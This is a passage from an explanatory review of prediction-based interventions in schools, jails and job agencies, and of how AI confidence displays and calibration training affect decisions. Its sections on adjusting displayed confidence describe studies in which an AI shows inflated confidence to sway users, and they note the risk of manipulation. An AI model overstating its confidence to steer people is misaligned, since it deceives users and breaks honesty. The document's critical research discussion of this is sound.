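The school-based list also leaves out struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test were not on the list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff have more time for them.

They argue for spending on schools because dropouts are concentrated in a few of them. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools, with graduation rates near 70%, account for 10% of its dropouts. Raising those schools to the state average of 90% would remove two thirds of their dropouts, or nearly 7% of the state's total. Money for whole schools can also pay for smaller classes and better buildings, which a counsellor can't assign to one student.

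But 20 points is a large rise to expect. Perdomo and colleagues note that 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. They did not test whether extra spending would achieve such a rise or what it would cost. Their results show that the state could find the schools in greatest need without individual scores, but not that spending on those schools would work. They also warn against applying the findings to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

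### Ignored scores or ineffective help

Website records from 2018 to 2021 show that about two thirds of districts logged on at least once a year, and that larger districts and those with lower graduation rates did so more often. Schools may still have ignored the forecasts, which is one possible reason for the uncertain effect, because a login doesn't show that anyone acted on what they saw.

Clune and Jared Knowles, the system's builder, reported in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (2016) that the link between the scores and the help students received was weaker than it could be. They wrote that such a policy often has "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school". The department could supply data and training, but it couldn't make schools use them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the department never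 prescribed how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Without those records, nobody can tell whether high-risk students got help that didn't work or no extra help.

The cut-off comparison could also miss a real benefit. Schools saw the scores as well as the labels and could set their own thresholds. A counsellor who helped every student with a score below 80 would have treated students at 75.4 and 75.6 alike. The estimated effect of the high-risk label would then be zero in that school, even if the counsellor had noticed some of those students only because of DEWS. This is plausible, because Clune and Knowles report that some students on the state's lists were missing from the schools' own lists.

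Randomised trials elsewhere suggest that schools find it hard to help students effectively even when they try. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grades were no less common. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* tested a well-established student support programme on 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. Its overall effect on graduation was small and not statistically significant, although results varied between sites and over time. If intensive support has so little effect, identifying more accurately who should receive it can't improve outcomes much.

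A warning alone may do even less. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated emails that a German university sent to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. The average effect was not significant. Students who had been active before the warning registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades, while inactive students didn't respond. In more structured degree programmes, the emails slightly increased the probability of dropping out, so the forecast may have helped cause the outcome it predicted.

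### Where a risk ranking did help

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that field experiments on automated decision systems are still uncommon. One from Kansas had a more encouraging result. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) worked with Johnson County, whose mental health team could contact 100 extra people a month. The researchers' model predicted which people with a history of mental health needs would return to jail within the next year.

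Rodolfa and colleagues recognised that the people most likely to return to jail might not be the ones outreach could help most. They therefore randomly assigned people at high, medium and low risk to an outreach group or a comparison group. The outreach team did not know who was in which tier. In the highest-risk tier, more than half of the comparison group went back to jail within a year. Outreach also worked best in that tier, where it affected people's use of mental health services, ambulance calls and contact with the criminal justice system.

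Unlike Wisconsin, the county had a specific service to offer and tested whom it helped. The trial supports contacting the people at highest risk, but it doesn't show that finding them required a sophisticated model. In an earlier check on past records, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail, compared with about 73 of the 100 people with the most jail bookings in the previous year.

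### When better prediction is worth its cost

An agency with a limited budget can improve its forecasts or pay for more staff to see more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare these options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using German records of 274,515 jobseekers. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, which German law defines as long-term. Their model for predicting how long each period would last explained 15% of the variation (an R² of 0.15), which they say is typical for forecasts of people's lives.

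Of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 will become long-term unemployed. If the agency interviews the 100 with the worst forecasts, it will reach 42 of those 150 people (28%). Interviewing 100 jobseekers at random would reach 15. With 250 interviews based on the forecasts, the agency would reach 84 (56%). It would need about 400 interviews to reach three quarters of them, whereas with perfect forecasts it could reach all of them in 150.

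Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues define the prediction-access ratio as

(gain from expanding capacity) / (gain from improving prediction),

where the gain is the increase in the share of the target group that the agency reaches. They usually compare one extra percentage point of the population interviewed with one extra point of R². The agency should expand capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better forecasts, is less than this ratio.

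They give a formula for the share of the target group reached in a simplified model where outcomes and errors follow bell curves. With 15% of people in the target group, 15% interviewed and an R² of 0.15, an extra point of capacity reaches about 1.6% more of the target group, while an extra point of R² reaches about 0.7% more. The ratio is about 2.4, so the agency should hire more staff unless a point of capacity costs more than 2.4 times as much as a point of R², in which case better forecasts are the better investment.

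Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". The first improvements matter most because the share of people in need that an agency reaches depends on the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is the square root of R². Raising R² from 0 to 0.01 raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, but raising R² from 0.15 to 0.16 raises the correlation only from about 0.39 to 0.40. Better prediction becomes valuable again when forecasts are almost perfect and the agency can interview about as many people as it needs to find. In between, where most real systems operate, interviewing more people usually has a larger effect than improving predictions.

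A simpler model may also be good enough. With a four-level decision tree, which fits on one sheet of paper, the share of high-risk jobseekers reached fell by 1% to 8%. An agency could make up the difference with some extra interviews. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) points out that employment agencies already hold very large datasets, so better forecasts usually require richer information about each person, which costs money to collect.

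These calculations count everyone the agency reaches as a success, whether or not the agency can help them. Suppose its support prevents long-term unemployment for one in ten of the people who would otherwise face it. With 250 interviews per 1,000 jobseekers, the agency reaches 84 such people and helps about 8. It would help about 11 with 400 interviews, or 15 with 250 interviews and perfect forecasts. If its support worked twice as well, it would help about 17 with the same staff and forecasts.

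## Experiments that alter the confidence people are shown

In an experiment, researchers can observe what people do with the scores they see, which Wisconsin's records don't show for school staff. People answer a question, see an AI's answer and its confidence level, and decide whether to change their own answer. Researchers can show some people a different confidence level for the same answer and measure how the number affects their decisions. Some of these experiments suggest that a calibrated number isn't always the most useful one to display.

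### Overstating the confidence of good advice

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people four kinds of question with two possible answers: which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and which income group someone in census data belonged to. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. They then saw the advice on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

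The researchers began by collecting data from 246 people, who changed their response in only about half of cases. They used these data to train a model of how people take advice. One neural network predicted whether a person would react to the advice at all, and another predicted how far they would move. The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve the simulated people's final answers. The change could not reverse the recommended answer. If A is the logarithm of the odds that this answer is right, the display shows the confidence whose log-odds are

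αA + β.

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. In a hypothetical case where both are 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%. The best setting had a large β, so the display never showed a confidence close to 50%.

In simulation, this change raised final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points when it was 79% accurate, and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

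The tests on real people used 50 new American participants for each task. Some saw the original confidence and others saw the overstated confidence. Overstatement improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. With 50 British participants per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The benefit therefore appeared in real people as well as in the simulation, but its size is uncertain because each British result compares two small groups.

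The conditions also favoured overstatement. In these tests the advice was right 90% of the time for paintings and 87% for cities, while people in the earlier sample had scored 64% and 71% without it, so anything that made people copy the advice more often was likely to help. The calibration error of 0.074 doesn't show whether the original confidence was too high or too low. Averages of many people's answers are often underconfident, and if these were, some of the apparent overstatement corrected that underconfidence.

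### When the AI is only slightly better than the user

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, got the opposite result with a similar task. Their 126 participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but it showed an average confidence of 60% to one group, 70% to another and 80% to the third. After ten practice questions, each participant answered 30 more without learning which answers were right.

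Advice from the calibrated AI raised accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 7.2 points for the overconfident AI and 6.5 for the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI more often when it was wrong (41% on the researchers' measure, against 28% for the calibrated AI). They also rejected the underconfident AI more often when it was right (83%, against 73% for the calibrated AI). Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and the three groups trusted the AI about equally.

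People scored about 65% on these photographs without help. If the calibrated group started near that level, it finished at about 77%, above the AI's own 70%, so its members must have had some skill at choosing which advice to follow. Because the AI's accuracy was so close to their own, they had much more to gain from knowing when to follow it than from following it more often.

### Labels that match the answer

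In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) reply directly to Vodrahalli and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The AI's scripted advice was right on ten of the puzzles and came labelled with high, medium or low confidence. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" advice (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" advice (0 to 4).

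Fregosi and colleagues use an unusual definition of calibration. They count advice as calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated in the opposite cases. But an adviser whose 90% confidence is accurate will still be wrong one time in ten, and this definition would call that wrong advice miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares confidence labels that indicated which answers were right with labels that indicated the opposite. That is a much larger difference than the one between an accurate adviser and one that overstates all its confidence levels by ten points. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two kinds of advice came with different puzzles, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty or learning may have affected the results.

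Labels that understated the AI's confidence did more damage than labels that overstated it. On an index where values above 1 mean that people reject correct advice more often than they accept it, miscalibrated advice scored 6.29 and calibrated advice 0.54. The corresponding index for abandoning a right answer in favour of wrong advice rose only from 0.14 with calibrated advice to 0.46 with miscalibrated advice, so most people who started with the right answer kept it even when the AI was confidently wrong.

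### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Vodrahalli and colleagues learned their adjustment from data on the tasks themselves. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, took theirs from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. According to this theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

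w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, an estimate from a survey of Americans. With that value, people treat 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%. The correction reverses the formula, so the adviser reports about 91% to make people act as if an event had an 80% chance, and about 14% to convey 20%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers, with small bonuses for good decisions. Participants saw a neural network's raw or recalibrated probabilities, with or without the correction, except for a control group that saw forecasts unrelated to the outcomes. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but hardly changed how closely people's actions tracked the forecasts. Adding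 the correction to the calibrated forecasts made actions track them significantly more closely in both experiments. Outside the control group, people reported similar trust whichever version they saw.

However, people's actions can track the forecast more closely without their decisions being better. The umbrella carrier who acts on any forecast of 10% or more takes the umbrella almost every day, so the carrier's decisions are right even though they barely track the forecast. Correlation is also unaffected by any error that shifts all the numbers, and people's responses to them, by the same amount. Nizri and colleagues found no benefit from calibration and Li and colleagues found a large one, but for these reasons both results could be correct.

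### Why the results clash

The task can't explain the whole disagreement, because two of the experiments used photographs of American cities. The AI's accuracy is a more likely explanation.

| Task | People alone | Advice | Effect of overstated confidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 64% | 90% | +8.5 points |
| Cities (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 71% | 87% | +1.7 points |
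| Cities (Li and colleagues) | 65% | 70% | −4.7 points |

If people and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is right in 84% of the cases where exactly one of them is right about a painting, so a person who switches to the AI's answer usually gains. The same calculation gives only 56% for the experiment by Li and colleagues. People who switch because of an inflated number are also likely to switch on questions where the uninflated number would have discouraged them, which may be why the net effect was negative. For the logic puzzles the figure is 74%, which fits the finding that rejecting good advice was the larger problem.

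Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. The formula used by Vodrahalli and colleagues keeps the AI's answers in the same order of confidence, so people can still see which advice is stronger, whereas the mismatched labels in the puzzle experiment remove that information. Stakes don't explain the conflicting results, because none of the experiments varied them and participants could gain at most a few dollars. None of the experiments tested professionals on their own work.

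### A calibrated number that misleads a rational user

These experiments treat misreading the displayed confidence as the user's mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even a user who reasons sensibly can decide badly when shown a calibrated number. Gopalan and Hu's guarantee that users do best by trusting a calibrated forecast doesn't apply to a doctor who has other information about the patient.

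In an invented example, an AI uses scans to estimate each of 200 patients' chance of benefiting from a drug. It gives half of them a 20% chance and the other half a 40% chance. Their doctor sees the same scans but also knows the patients, and is either doubtful or hopeful about each one.

| Doctor's view | AI says 20% | AI says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 4 of 80 benefit (5%) | 4 of 20 benefit (20%) |
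| Hopeful | 16 of 20 benefit (80%) | 36 of 80 benefit (45%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 20 patients in the first column and 40 in the second benefit. The doctor's judgment is also informative, since 52% of the patients the doctor is hopeful about benefit, compared with only 8% of those the doctor is doubtful about. But among the patients the doctor is hopeful about, a higher number from the AI means a lower chance of benefit. This is because a doctor who is hopeful despite a poor scan must have strong evidence from elsewhere, while one who is hopeful about a good scan may be relying only on the scan.

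If treating needlessly is as bad as failing to treat, the best policy is to treat only the 20 hopeful cases with a forecast of 20%, which leads to 48 mistakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user rational if higher confidence, whether the AI's or the user's own, never makes them less willing to act. A rational doctor who treats the hopeful patients at 20% must also treat them at 40%, so the first policy is not rational in this sense. The best rational policy is to treat all the hopeful cases, which leads to 56 mistakes.

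Their remedy is a condition called human alignment. Write h for the user's confidence before seeing the AI's, and b for the AI's. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

Alignment requires the event to be at least as likely when both the person and the AI are more confident. Under perfect alignment, some rational policy is also the best possible one. If violations are no larger than α, apart from a small share of cases, and each right decision scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the best rational policy scores at most 2.5α below the best possible policy.

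A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would first ask for the doctor's view, then report 5%, 20%, 80% or 45%. The doctor could treat every patient whose reported figure is above 50% and make only the 48 unavoidable mistakes.

### Testing alignment on people

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for the pattern in 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans, which Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. Alignment was best for the city photographs, where the largest violation was about 1 percentage point, and worst for the census questions, where it was about 30. The city task was also the only one in which people with advice did better than the advice alone, though by a tiny margin (an AUC of 84.7% against 84.4%). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution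 because the four tasks differ in many other respects.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment that kept the task the same. They recruited 703 people for a card game, but 302 of them only supplied data for adjusting the AI. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could guess again. They played 24 rounds and earned 12 pence a point.

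Three groups of about 100 players had the same AI but saw different selections of cards. In the least aligned group, the selection leaned towards the AI's estimate. If the pile had more red cards than the AI suggested, these players tended to see too few red ones, so their confidence fell when it should have risen. In the other two groups, the share of players who corrected a bad first guess by switching to the better colour was at least 15 percentage points higher. Measured calibration error would not have revealed this difference, since it was lowest in the least aligned group (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090).

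That comparison changed both what the players knew and how well it fitted with the AI's number. A fourth group gives a cleaner test of changing the displayed confidence, because its players saw cards selected in the same misleading way but the AI adjusted its estimate to the confidence they had stated. The largest alignment violation fell from 20 points to 12, and players chose the better colour about 2 points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the player's first guess had been right but weak when it had been wrong. Alignment seems to matter, but this method recovered only a small part of the loss from poor alignment.

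Alignment may also help people learn when to trust an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a user who finds out after every decision what would have been best. With four levels of personal confidence and twelve from the AI, the user has 48 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, the user needs to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of personal confidence. In general, with H personal levels and B AI levels, the total loss from learning over T decisions can grow at least as fast as √(HBT). With alignment, a simple method keeps it to about √(HT log T), however many levels the AI uses. The method also worked on records from the card game and the earlier four tasks, where alignment was imperfect. But these tests used learning algorithms, so they don't show that people learn faster.

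### Users' own confidence drifts towards the AI's

Adjusting to the user's confidence works only if that confidence carries information of its own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that working with an AI can reduce that information. In their study, 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, answering 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People alone were right about 64% of the time.

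When people worked with the AI, their confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of the change remained after they stopped working with the AI. The change didn't depend significantly on whether people took advice from the AI, shared decisions with it or just watched it decide. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the change.

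During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less sure than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate people had been slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but that link disappeared once they began working with the AI. There was no comparison group without the AI, however, so some of the change might have happened anyway. The experiment also used only one average level of AI confidence. If the effect depends on the number displayed, inflating an AI's confidence would make many users more sure of themselves as well as of the AI.

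### Should an adviser shade the number?

The argument for altering the displayed confidence depends on how people respond to it. If people act on 91% as they should act on 80%, then when the correct figure is 80%, showing 91% conveys it better. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjustment as a nudge that helps users understand what 70% confidence implies, and they have some evidence that it improves decisions.

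They also agree that their AI can mislead users and say their method is not yet suitable for practical use. A user who sees "91%" will take it as a claim about how often such events happen, and that claim is false. The translation defence also assumes that people misunderstand the number. But prospect theory's weights come from choices between gambles, and a person who avoids a risky option may understand the odds but dislike the risk, in which case altering the number would override their preference.

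Even if most people misread probabilities, some don't, and inflating a forecast to offset the misreading can harm them. Suppose an adviser reports every 80% chance as 91%. One user underweights high probabilities as the formula predicts. He should act only above 75%, because he loses 0.75 if he acts needlessly and 0.25 if he fails to act when needed. When told 80%, he treats it as 68%, doesn't act and loses 0.20 on average. When told 91%, he acts and loses 0.15. Another user takes numbers literally and should act only above 85%, with losses of 0.85 and 0.15. When told 80%, she doesn't act and loses 0.12. When told 91%, she acts and loses 0.17. The inflated forecast reduces his average loss by 0.05 and increases hers by the same amount. It also leads her to expect a loss of only about 0.08, and decision calibration rules out this kind of gap between expected and actual average loss. Software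 that takes the forecast as an input will always use the number literally, as she does.

The effect on trust is harder to judge because no experiment has told users that an adviser was exaggerating for their benefit. The nearest evidence is a second experiment in which Li and colleagues told another 126 people in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. People followed the overconfident AI less often when it was wrong, but they also rejected it more often when it was right. Its advice raised their accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without the warning. Their trust in its answers fell, although the answers were as accurate as before. Exaggeration that works in a one-hour experiment could therefore backfire once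 users find out. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's reactions stay the same over time and did not test repeated use.

Li and colleagues ask whether developers with good intentions should be free to adjust the confidence they show, since a developer with a financial interest could use the same technique against users. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) models a forecaster who wants to influence a listener and is penalized for failing a calibration test. An informed forecaster can always be calibrated by telling the truth, but may prefer not to be if the penalty is low. If a regulator permitted helpful exaggeration, a failed test would no longer be clear evidence of manipulation. A developer could publish the adjustment formula so that auditors could reverse it, but users could reverse it too, and nobody has tested whether the adjustment would still work on them.

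On this evidence, the case for secretly altering the confidence shown to users is weak. The measured benefit comes from brief tasks in which the advice was much better than the users' own judgment, and a developer who knows the advice is that much better can tell users so.

### Changing the display instead

Some of the benefit may be possible without showing users a false confidence level. The best adjustment in the 2022 study mainly kept advice from looking so tentative that people overlooked it. A display could make the recommendation more prominent and leave its stated confidence at 60%. It could also show the AI's overall accuracy next to its confidence in the current answer. Li and colleagues recommend helping users distinguish accuracy from confidence, because participants who distrusted the AI's confidence levels came to distrust its answers too.

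Fregosi and colleagues used verbal labels partly because people disagree about what percentages mean. They note that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But a label hides the difference between 76% and 95%, which matters to a user whose threshold for acting lies between them. The display could instead keep the calibrated number and add the user's threshold, for example "80% chance; treatment is worthwhile above 75%". This would help users who underweight high probabilities without misleading those who read them literally, provided the adviser knows each user's losses. None of these experiments tested such a display.

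Adjusting the forecast to the user's stated confidence changes the number but keeps it calibrated. If the AI tells a hopeful doctor that a patient has an 80% chance of benefiting, 80% of patients given that forecast do benefit. The doctor would need to understand that the figure already includes their own opinion. Otherwise a doctor who hears 45% might count their own hopefulness twice and treat a patient who will probably not benefit. The AI's developers would also have to keep checking what "hopeful" means, because the doctor's confidence may drift towards the AI's forecasts.

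## Chatbots trained to state their confidence

In those experiments, researchers chose the number that people saw beside an answer. A chatbot states its own confidence in the reply, as a number or in phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think", so developers who want that confidence to be calibrated have to train the model for it. The usual training works against calibration. Developers teach language models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program compares each answer with the correct one, and successful attempts become more likely. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a lucky guess scores the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" scores the same as a confident mistake.

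### Adding the Brier loss to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the reward depend on the model's confidence too. In each reply, the model reasons about the question, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program sets y to 1 if the answer matches the answer key and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

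y − (q − y)².

The second term is the Brier loss of the stated confidence. With 90% confidence, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. With 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores only −0.01. The model writes 32 replies to every question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The two terms might seem to conflict. If the Brier loss were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward removes this temptation. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected Brier loss is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any forecast, so the expected reward is

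p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². This is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. If the model has two candidate answers with probabilities of 60% and 30%, replies that state those probabilities earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average, and an absurd answer stated with zero confidence earns 0. The best reply therefore gives the answer most likely to be correct, with calibrated confidence.

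The proof relies on the Brier loss never exceeding 1. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit. Under it, an honest reply with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the absurd answer would score higher. A larger reward for correctness would fix this case, but Damani and colleagues show that no fixed reward is large enough for every probability.

### What the training achieved

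The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that held the answer, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

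| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

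The model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it claimed 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Adding the Brier loss almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with accuracy less than a percentage point lower. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only to 0.34.

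The low calibration error partly reflects an overall level of confidence closer to the model's accuracy. The new model's Brier loss on HotpotQA was 0.21, and a model that claimed 62% confidence in every answer would have had a loss of about 0.235. The new model's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.69, but a user could not rely on it to pick out the mistakes.

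Calibration was also much worse on unfamiliar questions. The error was 0.21, meaning that stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidence in conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%. Training on mathematics reduced the error on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but the error on other subjects was still 0.25.

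### Newer versions and what developers report

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method from a single answer to a distribution over several, because ordinary training tends to concentrate a model's replies on one. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the correctness-minus-Brier reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers use a second language model as a judge. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) calibrated the judge instead of the model being trained. Their judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and they adjusted those estimates using 1,024 labelled answers. A small model trained on the judge's probabilities improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics test, about the same as one trained with the answer key (76.9%). However, on problems that the model mostly failed,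 the judge gave the model's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were. The method also doesn't train the model to state its own confidence, so users could get more accurate answers and still not know which ones to trust.

Developers disclose little about this part of training. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for an AI company, note that the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two leading Chinese models, describe AI judges but don't report whether the judges' scores are calibrated. The report on the earlier Kimi K2 lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) mentions a company, TypeSafe, that advertises "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the details. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often erodes calibration.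 They also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, among other sources, when discussing reasoning models that hallucinate more. These sources don't show whether any widely used chatbot has been trained with a scoring-rule reward.

### Questions with an answer key

Every question in these experiments has an answer that no reply can change. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once the model has answered, the result of the check is settled, so the model's confidence reflects only what it doesn't know. For HotpotQA, the check requires the answer to match the key exactly, so the model learns to estimate the chance that its wording will match, which is slightly different from the chance that it is right.

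Users also ask questions such as "will this treatment work for me?" No answer key exists when the chatbot replies, and the reply may affect whether the user takes the treatment, keeps taking it or sees a doctor. Questions about elections or prices are an intermediate case, because their answers are also unknown when the model replies, but a reply that nobody reads during training can't affect them. Damani and colleagues borrow a detail of their training from a 2025 paper by Benjamin Turtel and others on using reinforcement learning to predict future events.

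A model could be well calibrated on questions with fixed answers and still be wrong about outcomes that depend on its own advice. How much this matters depends on how many people act on chatbots' advice and whether the stated confidence affects what they do.

### Relying on confident wording

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how people respond to confidence expressed in phrases instead of numbers. For each of French, German and Japanese, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people and gave them 30 difficult geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Separately, the researchers asked AI models thousands of multiple-choice questions and counted how often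 strongly worded answers were wrong. The figures below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as the chance that someone relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its confidence phrases were weak. The hedging protected users less than we might expect, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A developer who trained a model to use "I think" correctly in English therefore could not just translate the phrase.

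It is less clear whether people relied on the answers too much. If 11% of strongly worded English answers are wrong, relying on one is reasonable as long as a mistake is less than about nine times as bad as having to look up the answer. The product also combines reliance on geography questions with errors on a different set of questions, and it is accurate only if people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. That is plausible here because participants never saw the answers, but real users do and may notice a mistake.

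Leaving confidence out doesn't solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones, and models rarely express uncertainty unless asked.

### When two AIs disagree

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people who saw complete answers and had a reason to answer correctly. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and drafted teammates from 16 AI systems. On some questions (387 decisions), the AIs could answer without permission unless the team had muted them. On others (1,440 decisions), the team agreed on its own answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and made a final choice.

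The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. A randomly chosen AI teammate's answers were right 59.4% of the time. Confidence scores contributed little to the teams' improvement. When teams revised an answer, they cited agreement between AIs in 54.8% of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0% and a confidence score in only 2.2%. Following the scores led to the right answer just 52.3% of the time.

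The systems came from different developers, and their confidence scores weren't comparable. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Explanations were sometimes more useful than the scores. In one case, an AI supported a team's answer with 95% confidence. Another AI gave a different, correct answer with 80% confidence and quoted the question itself, which persuaded the team to give up its own answer.

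Teams also judged their AIs by results. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. When their AIs disagreed, teams improved from 27% to 75% at picking the right one over the tournament, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't get that kind of practice.

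Gor and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed these decisions and can't tell what caused them. The players may have ignored the scores because the scores were poor, in which case calibrating them could make them more influential. Agreement influenced the players more than confidence did, and it could mislead them. When a team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

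### How many people follow health advice

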